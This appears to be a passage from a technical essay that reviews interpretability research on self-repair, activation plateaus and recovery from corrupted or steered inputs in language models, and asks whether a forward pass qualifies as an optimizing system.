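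The swaps are harder to explain by a comfortable lead alone, because the layer that now runs first has to work without its neighbour's output. Lad and colleagues take the small effect as evidence that some layers give much the same result in either order. This would be true if neighbouring layers mostly add independent contributions, or if each layer improves whatever guess it receives, as the iterative inference hypothesis holds.

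### Small shifts and stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used disturbances whose size they could vary continuously. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". For each prompt they recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, which gave two vectors, A and B. They then ran the first prompt again and replaced A with a mixture:

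A + α(B − A)

They increased α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. At each step they measured how far the stream after the last layer was from its position in the undisturbed pass, and divided this by the distance at α = 1.

For the prompts about the house, this relative distance hardly rose at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. If the model responded evenly, it would have risen in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains stable regions with narrow boundaries between them, and that a small change within a region has little effect on the output. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. For two prompts with similar meanings, about a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust, the line was nearly straight, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within a single region.

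They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was almost absent before training and grew steeper as training went on. It was also steeper in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite trend with size for missing heads, since the larger Pythia models repaired a smaller share of the loss. The two studies measured different things in different models, but tolerance of one disturbance can't be used as a measure of tolerance of another.

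The plateaus also depend on where the stream starts. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report plateaus around states the model produces from real text, but not around random points with a similar distribution. So the model isn't insensitive to small changes everywhere. They suggest that it may have a mechanism for correcting errors.

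In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the effect. In recordings of the residual stream after every layer, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper from layer to layer. The plateaus remained when they held the attention outputs constant while varying the mixture, but disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant instead. A version of the model from which Baroni and colleagues had removed normalisation gave almost the same curves, so the effect doesn't require the rescaling that accounts for part of self-repair.

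### A flat response and a return

A plateau looks like recovery, because the output ends up close to where it would have been. But a flat response and a return to the earlier state are different things, and the running sum makes the difference easy to write down. Let x be the stream before a layer in the undisturbed pass, g(x) the layer's output and δ the shift the experimenter has added. After the layer, the shift is:

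new shift = δ + g(x + δ) − g(x)

If the layer's response is perfectly flat, g(x + δ) equals g(x) and the shift δ stays in the stream unchanged. To return the stream to its earlier path, the layer has to write something that points against δ.

A relative distance can fall in either case. In the invented figures below, an experimenter moves the stream 1 unit from A towards B, which is 10 units from A.

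| | Later layers ignore the shift | Later layers undo the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shift at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from A to B at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Shift after the last layer | 1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from A to B after the last layer | 100 | 10 |
| Relative shift, start and end | 10%, then 1% | 10%, then 1% |

In the left-hand column, the layers have moved the two prompts' states further apart, and the original shift has become too small by comparison to matter. Only the right-hand column shows a return. Janiak and colleagues' curves are consistent with either column. So are those of Shinkle and Heimersheim, who also measured relative distances, although they describe the intermediate states as pulled towards the two original prompts. They found that the MLPs respond much more strongly at the boundary than elsewhere. We would expect this from the left-hand column, but it doesn't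 rule out some return within the plateaus. To help decide between the two, one could record the size of the shift itself after each layer and check whether it falls below its starting value.

Patrawala and colleagues give more direct evidence that layers can remove what an earlier layer wrote. When they strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition changed roughly in line with it. In some directions, the next layer cancelled the contribution one for one, so it would remove any error the first layer wrote there, along with anything useful. This kind of cancelling can't explain plateaus in general either, since GPT-2 has plateaus but showed no consistent cancelling between neighbouring layers.

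### Which shifts a model tolerates

A network that corrected errors in its residual stream would need some way to distinguish them from information. Features in superposition overlap, so each active feature produces small stray signals along the others. According to one theory, a network that computes with such features has to suppress these stray signals while still responding to real ones. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the theory's prediction that the network should be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push divided between two.

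They found candidate directions by subtracting average activations, for example those for sentences about "she" from those for the same sentences about "he". They rotated the residual stream towards a direction, without changing its length, until the effect near the end of the network crossed a threshold. The sine of the angle at that point, s, measures how large a push the plateau withstands. If s₁ and s₂ are the values for two directions alone, and φ sets the mixture between them, their model of the response is:

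(s·cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s·sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

At p = 2, dividing a push between the two directions makes no difference once each has been scaled by its own sensitivity. Above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a push along either direction alone. The median p was 2.30 for the candidate feature directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.02 for random ones. The candidate directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, with up to 9 billion parameters. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the one family that did not fit their results.)

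The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.30 means that an even mixture of the two has to be about 5% larger than a perturbation along either one to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true p is probably higher, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

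They also accept that plateaus may not come from error correction. Training might have made the model robust in some other way, perhaps by giving its states broad basins of attraction, or later layers might move unfamiliar states back towards familiar ones. In any of these cases, the model has no record of its state before the disturbance. A large enough push towards B moves the residual stream across the boundary, and the later layers then treat B as the input. A push along a feature direction resembles information the network is built to use, so the network should respond to it.

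### Corrupted prompts

An error in the prompt leaves every component intact but gives all of them the wrong input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied when a model still gives the right answer despite such errors. They trained two small transformers, with attention heads but no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and then overwrote some of the numbers. The larger model, which has ten layers, was right 95% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, 67% when they replaced 30%, and 23% when they replaced 50%.

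Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the training sequences contained no errors. But they trained both models with dropout, which gave the models some practice with missing information. The task also makes recovery easier, because the experimenters never overwrote the last number and a long sequence with a constant step repeats that step many times. A model can therefore find the answer from the remaining numbers without reconstructing the overwritten ones.

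They ran similar tests on five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences. A question about which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The answer choices stayed intact, so a model could sometimes pick the right one, "dry palms", by guessing or from general knowledge.

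The scoring also makes some recoveries doubtful. For several analyses, Garg and Beck count an answer as repaired if its F1 score, which measures how much its words overlap with the right answer's, is at least 0.5. "Wet palms" would pass, because one of its two words matches.

To trace the damage through the network, they ran the corrupted prompt and replaced the stream at selected positions with its values from the clean run. They then measured how much the right answer's logit changed, in either direction. At the first layer of the ten-layer model, replacing a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, and near the end of the network almost all the effect came from replacing the last position. The effect shifted between positions in broadly the same way in the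 pretrained models.

Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process of repair. A simpler reading is that it shows where the effects of the corruption travel. The model predicts from the last position, so any difference between the two prompts has to reach that position to affect the answer, whether or not the model recovers.

They also combined corruption with damage to the attention heads. They made four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time attend equally to every available position. The table gives the ten-layer model's accuracy, averaged over which layer was damaged.

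| Numbers overwritten | All heads intact | 4 heads disabled | 6 heads disabled | 8 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

At 10% corruption, no single layer's attention pattern could have been essential. If disabling one layer's heads had reduced accuracy to zero, the average over ten layers would have fallen by almost a tenth. At higher corruption, a moderate loss at one layer could go unnoticed in the averages. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery depends on what has accumulated in the residual stream, not on a particular set of heads. But they did not disable heads in several layers at once, so the layers may compensate for one another.

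### How failures differ from recoveries

In the ten-layer model, Garg and Beck compared the direction of the stream at the last position in the corrupted and clean runs. When the model recovered, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.95 through every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

On average, the successful runs stayed close to the clean one at the last position. If the model had been pushed off course and then recovered, the similarity should have dropped and risen again. This looks more like resistance to the disturbance than recovery from it, although corrections at other positions could have kept the errors from reaching the last one. The pattern was less clear in the pretrained models, where successes and failures often had similar directions.

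Garg and Beck also tested how the right answer's logit changes as the last position moves from its clean state to its corrupted one. They used the slope at the clean state to predict the change at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the distance. The prediction stayed fairly accurate for successful runs. For failures in the pretrained models, the error was about twice as large as for successes at a quarter of the distance and four times as large at the full distance. Larger displacements don't seem to explain the gap, because the failures' error also grew three to nine times as fast with displacement.

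Garg and Beck attribute the growing ratio to curvature, since an error caused by curvature increases with the square of the distance. But if the errors in both groups grew with the square, their ratio would stay the same. A growing ratio suggests a more abrupt change further from the clean state, as we would expect if the failures had crossed the boundary of a stable region, though Garg and Beck did not test for one.

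Training can help a model withstand more corruption. Garg and Beck trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers overwritten. Its accuracy had previously fallen to 50% at a corruption level of 40%, but after this training it fell that far only at 90%. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed.

### Recovery while generating text

A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running another forward pass on the result. Later passes can therefore use the tokens from earlier passes as input, including any mistakes. A single pass has no such feedback loop, because each layer runs only once and none receives the final prediction as input.

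McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a disturbance that continues while the model writes. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and, at every new token, added a vector to the residual stream that steered the model towards an unrelated subject. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and began again. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

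Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of almost 4,900 steered responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, the models did not start again in any of 7,892 responses. These figures include only corrections that the model stated, so they exclude any response that returned to the subject without comment.

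Further experiments support the idea that the model corrects itself partly by reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It attempted a correction in 7–13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those, so off-topic text alone can prompt a correction. With steering, the model attempted a correction in only 2–3% of cases and succeeded in about half of them.

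Once the model is back on the subject, its own on-topic text also helps keep it there. To test whether this alone could account for the improvement, McKenzie and colleagues supplied on-topic text of the same length and let the steered model continue from it. This improved the answer less than half as much as the model's own correction did. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half the quality of the corrected answers.

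Some internal components also seem to contribute. The activity of 26 directions in the residual stream differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. With that activity set to zero, 5.5% of responses started again, down from 7.4%. Zeroing random directions produced no reduction.

The feedback loop also works only within limits. Corrections were most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the level at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Stronger steering made the model repeat itself and recover less often. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track when it noticed a digression raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, mainly because it started again more often. The proportion of new attempts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

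## Does a self-repairing forward pass count as an optimizing system?

Flint classified a feed-forward network as an AI system that is not an optimizing system, but he gave no argument for this, and he wrote before researchers had reported self-repair in language models. An argument for the opposite conclusion needs four premises:

1. A forward pass has a state that changes over time, with the layers as its time steps.
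2. There is a small set of states, the target set, towards which it tends.
3. It reaches the target set from a much wider range of states.
4. It still does so when something disturbs it partway through.

Self-repair is evidence mainly for the fourth premise, and only after someone has said what the target is.

### Layers as time steps

The residual stream is the natural choice of state. It has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so a forward pass traces a path through a single space. Flint's definition requires the target set to lie inside the basin of attraction, so the first and last states must belong to the same space.

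Gupta and colleagues followed part of this path in undamaged Pythia models. After each layer, they applied the final normalisation and unembedding early and read off how far the right name led the wrong one in the sentences about Mary and John. In the four smaller models, the average lead rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. The answer does develop over the layers, then, although in the smaller models it doesn't simply climb to a final value and stay there. (The size of the peak depends on how one normalises the intermediate streams.)

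A more serious difficulty is that each layer has its own weights. A ball lifted back to where it started rolls down the valley again, but if someone resets the residual stream to its starting value after layer 30 of 32, the last two layers can't do what the first thirty did. The state therefore has to include the number of the next layer. Flint's definition allows this, since he treats the whole computer as the system and its memory records how far the program has got. But the system can recover from fewer disturbances as the pass goes on. After the last attention heads in a Pythia model, only the final normalisation can still respond.

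Including the layer number makes the description consistent, but it doesn't make the layers similar, so a later layer may not be able to do what an earlier one failed to do. McGrath and colleagues describe late MLP layers as having a "negative-feedback" effect, because these layers oppose the leading token less when earlier layers promote it less. In a heating system, the corrected temperature goes back to the same thermostat, whereas in a forward pass the corrected stream goes on to a different layer. The comparison with feedback therefore works only if that layer does a similar job.

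Some later layers can redo an earlier layer's work. Models tolerate swaps between neighbouring middle layers, and in GPT-2 small the backup heads start moving names when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda connect their iterative inference hypothesis with the Universal Transformer, which avoids the objection by applying the same layer repeatedly. An ordinary transformer satisfies the first premise, but whether a particular later layer can redo an earlier one's work has to be checked case by case.

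### Three possible targets

The strictest target is the residual stream as it would have been at the end of the undisturbed pass. Studies of self-repair give almost no evidence that the stream returns to that state, because they mostly measure one token's logit or the difference between two. Either measurement covers a single direction in a space that may have thousands of dimensions, so the stream could match the target in that direction and differ in all the others. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace other features that the ablated layer would have supplied, and they suggest testing this with several ablations at once. The complete set of logits would be nearly as strict a target. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the logits together almost determine the final normalised stream.

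A less demanding target is the logit of the answer, or its lead over a rival. An ablated pass will rarely match the original value exactly, so this target needs a tolerance. In the comparison where Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models, two models ended within 0.1 logits of their original lead, three within 0.25 and all six within 0.6. Someone who chose the tolerance after seeing these figures could reach almost any verdict. A tolerance of 0.6 would also be nearly as large as the 0.8-logit disturbance.

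The easiest target to reach is the same top token. Suppose three components each output a name, and the model predicts the name that most of them output. If all three output Mary, an experimenter can remove any one of them without changing the prediction. The other two do exactly what they did before, so self-repair is zero.

This arrangement meets a loose version of Flint's definition, since several different states lead to the same answer. But "Mary" was still ahead after the removal, so the system never left its target set, just as water in a capped bottle never leaves its own. A fair test needs an ablation large enough that "Mary" would fall behind if later components didn't react. Nagel's persistence condition also requires this.

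Gupta and colleagues ran such an ablation in GPT-2 XL, removing more and more of the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the strongest. Eventually, the remaining contributions would have put the wrong name ahead on average if they had not changed, but the right name still led, which majority voting can't explain. With ten heads removed, changes later in the forward pass restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of that, and the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51.

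So GPT-2 XL does keep the right name ahead by compensating for damage. But the target set is large, because half of all possible results count as success if the only criterion is which of two names leads. A convincing case would define the target set in advance as a narrow band around the undisturbed lead, and use ablations that push the lead well outside it.

### Disturbing the state or damaging the machinery

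Flint's program for computing √2 recovers when someone overwrites its estimate, but usually not when someone changes its code. It is unclear which of these an ablation resembles. For the later layers, zeroing a head's output is the same as subtracting that output from the residual stream, which is like overwriting the estimate. But the ablation also removes the head's part of the computation, which is like changing the code.

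Within one pass at one position, an ablation can correctly be called either a disturbance or damage, because each head acts only once there. It is like making Flint's program skip a step. The estimate falls slightly behind, and the remaining steps make up for it because each one works on whatever error is left. If later layers worked like that, it wouldn't matter which description we used.

The difference matters when the same head would have acted again, at another position or in a later pass. Gupta and colleagues did lasting damage to ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers with deliberately poor settings. The heads' own contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up for 68% of the loss.

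A self-repairing network looks more like a tree that survives losing a branch than like a program with faulty code, but it doesn't grow the missing part back. The damaged heads stay damaged, and the rest of the network compensates for them again in every forward pass. If there is a target, it concerns the output rather than the condition of the network.

### A correction and a counterweight can give the same line

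A partial recovery is hard to interpret even with a narrow target and a suitable disturbance. The following comparison uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the studies of self-repair.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" is 10 in the undisturbed pass. Head A contributes 4 and other components contribute 6. An experimenter ablates A, which leaves a logit of 6 and an error of 4. A later layer then moves the logit 70% of the way back to 10:

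new logit = x + 0.7(10 − x)

Here x is the logit before the correction. The layer adds 2.8, so the logit rises to 8.8 and the error shrinks to 1.2. A second layer that did the same would shrink it to 0.36, and after n such layers the error would be 4 × 0.3ⁿ. For any target T and any share k of the error that a layer removes, one step is:

new logit = x + k(T − x) = (1 − k)x + kT

With the numbers above, this is 0.3x + 7.

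Now take a network with no such correction. It contains a counterweight that reads only A's output and writes −0.7 times A's contribution. Another component works out the answer separately from the text and always adds 2.8. If A contributes a, the final logit is:

6 + a − 0.7a + 2.8 = 8.8 + 0.3a

Since x = 6 + a, this is again 0.3x + 7. The two networks produce the same logit at every strength of A. An experimenter who gradually turns A down and plots the logit will get the same straight line from both, and can't tell from it whether the network was correcting an error or already had a second source of the answer.

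This limits what a linear response to an ablation can show. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal from one or two important neurons in each of four models and found that most of the later components they tested responded linearly, as own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal, γ is the slope and "own" is a constant. They conclude that self-repair is the passive release of a coupling that exists before any ablation, rather than a reaction. A linear response is evidence against a backup that switches on at some threshold, but not against a proportional correction, k(T − x), which also exists before any disturbance and responds linearly. In matching units, its slope is −k and its constant is kT.

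A better argument for their view is that a part that corrects towards the undisturbed logit should add nothing when there is no error. But the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues tracked most closely opposed the right answer in the intact model too. In Pythia-410M, two copy suppression heads reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in undamaged passes, a quarter of the final lead. On its own, a counterweight that writes −kx corrects towards zero, so it pushes the logit away from its undisturbed value.

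A defender of the optimizing reading can rightly reply that the correction may be spread over several components, with one writing −kx and another kT. Flint's definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require any single part to do the correcting. Neither a graded ablation nor an inventory of the parts can therefore settle the matter, which requires testing the two networks under other disturbances.

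### Tests that would tell them apart

The table adds a third network, in which a spare part makes up 70% of any shortfall in A's output and otherwise does nothing. All three networks output 8.8 when A is missing.

| Disturbance | Correction towards 10 | Counterweight to A plus second source | Spare part for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A removed | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| A doubled | 11.2 | 11.2 | 14 |
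| A intact, 4 logits removed elsewhere | 8.8 | 6 | 6 |

Doubling A distinguishes a spare part from a correction or a counterweight, because a spare part should not respond to an excess. Ahmad and colleagues never raised the signal above its intact strength. They only scaled it down, through zero, to several times its opposite. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, which fits a correction or a counterweight but not a spare part.

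Removing the same amount from somewhere other than A distinguishes a correction from a counterweight, because a part that reads the whole logit responds to any error in it, while a counterweight to A responds only to A. Gong and colleagues came close to this test in GPT-2 small. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the answer and changed the model's predictions. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after the removal. A known backup head ranked above another head about 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the matched sets were removed.

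This suggests that the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any fall in Mary's lead. But Gong and colleagues matched the sets by the damage left after the network reacted. Removing the name movers left only 0.28 logits of damage, although the backup heads alone had added 1.11. The matched sets may simply have left less to repair. A stricter test would match the contribution removed, as Gupta and colleagues did when comparing models of different sizes.

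*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for the size of the disturbance differently, in a vision model. It compares real ablations with disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. If language models behave the same way, their self-repair compensates for particular losses and does not protect the output from disturbances in general.

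Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected backup heads, but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads then contributed about the same as before, or slightly less, whereas they contributed more after a full ablation. A head that compared the stream it read with a target should have responded to the missing signal. The result isn't decisive, because other components could still have put the answer into the stream. But it shows that the backup heads' response also depends on changes elsewhere in the network.

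Another test is to undo the first repair and see whether the network makes a second one, as builders would rebuild a wall that was knocked down. If an experimenter holds the first correcting layer of the correcting network at its undisturbed output, the next layer receives an error of 4 instead of 1.2, so it should add 2.8 instead of 0.84. A counterweight that depends only on A's output would add the same amount as before.

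Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads and the copy suppression heads at their original outputs while the retrieval heads were missing. Removing 0.797 logits from Pythia-410M then lowered the right name's lead by 0.728, and removing 0.795 from Pythia-1B lowered it by 0.815, so almost nothing else made up for the loss. This is evidence against repeated correction in these two models, though a few late layers may not leave enough room for a second attempt. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. That confirms that the backup heads do the repair, but it doesn't show that other components compensate when the backups are removed too.

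Researchers could also find out when the repair happens by calculating the right name's lead after every layer in both the ablated and the undisturbed pass, then comparing the two. Repeated correction would shrink the difference in steps, for example from 4 to 1.2 to 0.36, while a single replacement would cause one sudden drop. Several counterweights in a row could also shrink the difference gradually, so this test works best combined with a disturbance elsewhere.

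Finally, an experimenter can change the target by replacing, after the name movers have run, what later layers read at Mary's position with the corresponding vectors from a sentence about Anna. If later layers corrected the logits towards whatever answer the text now supported, they would raise "Anna" from 0 to 7 and lower "Mary" from 10 to 3. In the counterweight network, the second source would add its usual 2.8 to "Anna" instead of "Mary", leaving "Anna" at 2.8 and "Mary" at 7.2. A spare part would add nothing, because A has already produced its output. This would also test retargetability, since a small change to the state would have given the same layers a new target.

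### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel would exclude some forms of self-repair that Flint might accept. A counterweight that always writes −0.7 times A's contribution fails Nagel's independence condition, as a pendulum does, because the disturbance determines the response. The final normalisation also fails, because its scale is determined by the length of the residual stream vector.

Backup heads have a better claim. Their output depends on both the name movers' output and the names in the text, which they read from other positions. These two inputs can vary independently, since an experimenter can change the name in the text or ablate the name movers without doing the other.

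The wide variation Rushing and Nanda found between tokens also suggests that the response depends on something besides the size of the loss. That technically meets Nagel's condition, but it is awkward evidence for the optimizing reading, because a response that varies so much for the same loss is a poor way of reaching a target.

### Incomplete repair and overcorrection

Incomplete repair doesn't by itself show that a forward pass isn't an optimizing system. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree and allows a limit on the time available, and a forward pass may end before the error is fully corrected. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% is for all the later layers combined. If ten layers each removed about 11% of the remaining error, they would remove 70% in total, and more layers would remove more. But the one attention layer that took over in their main example looks like a single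 replacement, and a longer pass wouldn't improve on it.

Overcorrection doesn't rule out a target either. A correction with k between 1 and 2 overshoots, but if it repeats, it approaches the target from alternating sides. Pythia-1B repaired 128% of a loss of about 0.8 logits and ended 0.23 too high. Another step of the same kind would have left it about 0.06 too low. A forward pass has no further step after the last layer, so an overshoot at the output stays. If the target were instead to get the right name as far ahead as possible, the overshoot would count as a success, but the intact network would have failed, because it reached a smaller lead with all its heads working.

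Pythia-410M is the strongest case for calling a self-repairing forward pass an optimizing system. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits, the right name's lead ended about 0.05 above its original value, and when they removed about 0.8, it ended 0.07 above. We would expect a system that returns to a target to show this kind of nearly constant result after losses of different sizes. The 12-billion-parameter model, by contrast, lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits removed.

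Much of this difference comes from copy suppression. Weaker suppression made up for about 73% of a 0.5-logit loss in the smallest model, but little more than 10% in the largest. The suppressing heads normally take away 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest has more suppression to remove when the name is less strongly predicted. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need the suppression to reduce the excessive lead that builds up partway through the pass. The suppression and the excess tended to develop together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

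A system with a limited reserve can still be an optimizing system, since builders can run out of bricks too. But if the explanation is right, the suppression has something like a target, a moderate lead in ordinary passes, and recovery after an ablation is a by-product that lasts only until the reserve is used up.

Flint's definition allows for degrees, so on balance some forward passes count as weak optimizing systems, if the target is the correct name's lead and the disturbances are small losses from particular heads. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim, because the larger Pythia models stay well short of the target, the compensation seems to depend on which part is missing, and blocking the first repair leads to little further net repair in the two smallest models. Someone who requires a system to respond to the error itself, whatever its cause, should reject the classification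 until the tests with disturbances elsewhere give a different result.

### What a positive verdict would not show

If the tests favoured correction, the forward pass would resemble a tree or a ball in a valley, but it still wouldn't be an optimizer in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an internal search. The step (1 − k)x + kT only multiplies the current value by one number and adds another, so it doesn't search. A model might also contain a search, but recovery after an ablation isn't evidence of one.

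Self-repair also doesn't show that a model has goals about the world. The target in these experiments is a logit, or a difference between logits, for one prediction, and the next pass has a new text and a new target. If Mary's logit returns to 10, the model will probably write "Mary", but the experiments don't measure what happens after someone reads the name. If a system had a goal about the world and someone blocked one way of achieving it, the system would find another, over many passes and with information about what its earlier actions had done. A program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it act could pass or fail that test whether or not a single forward pass repairs itself.
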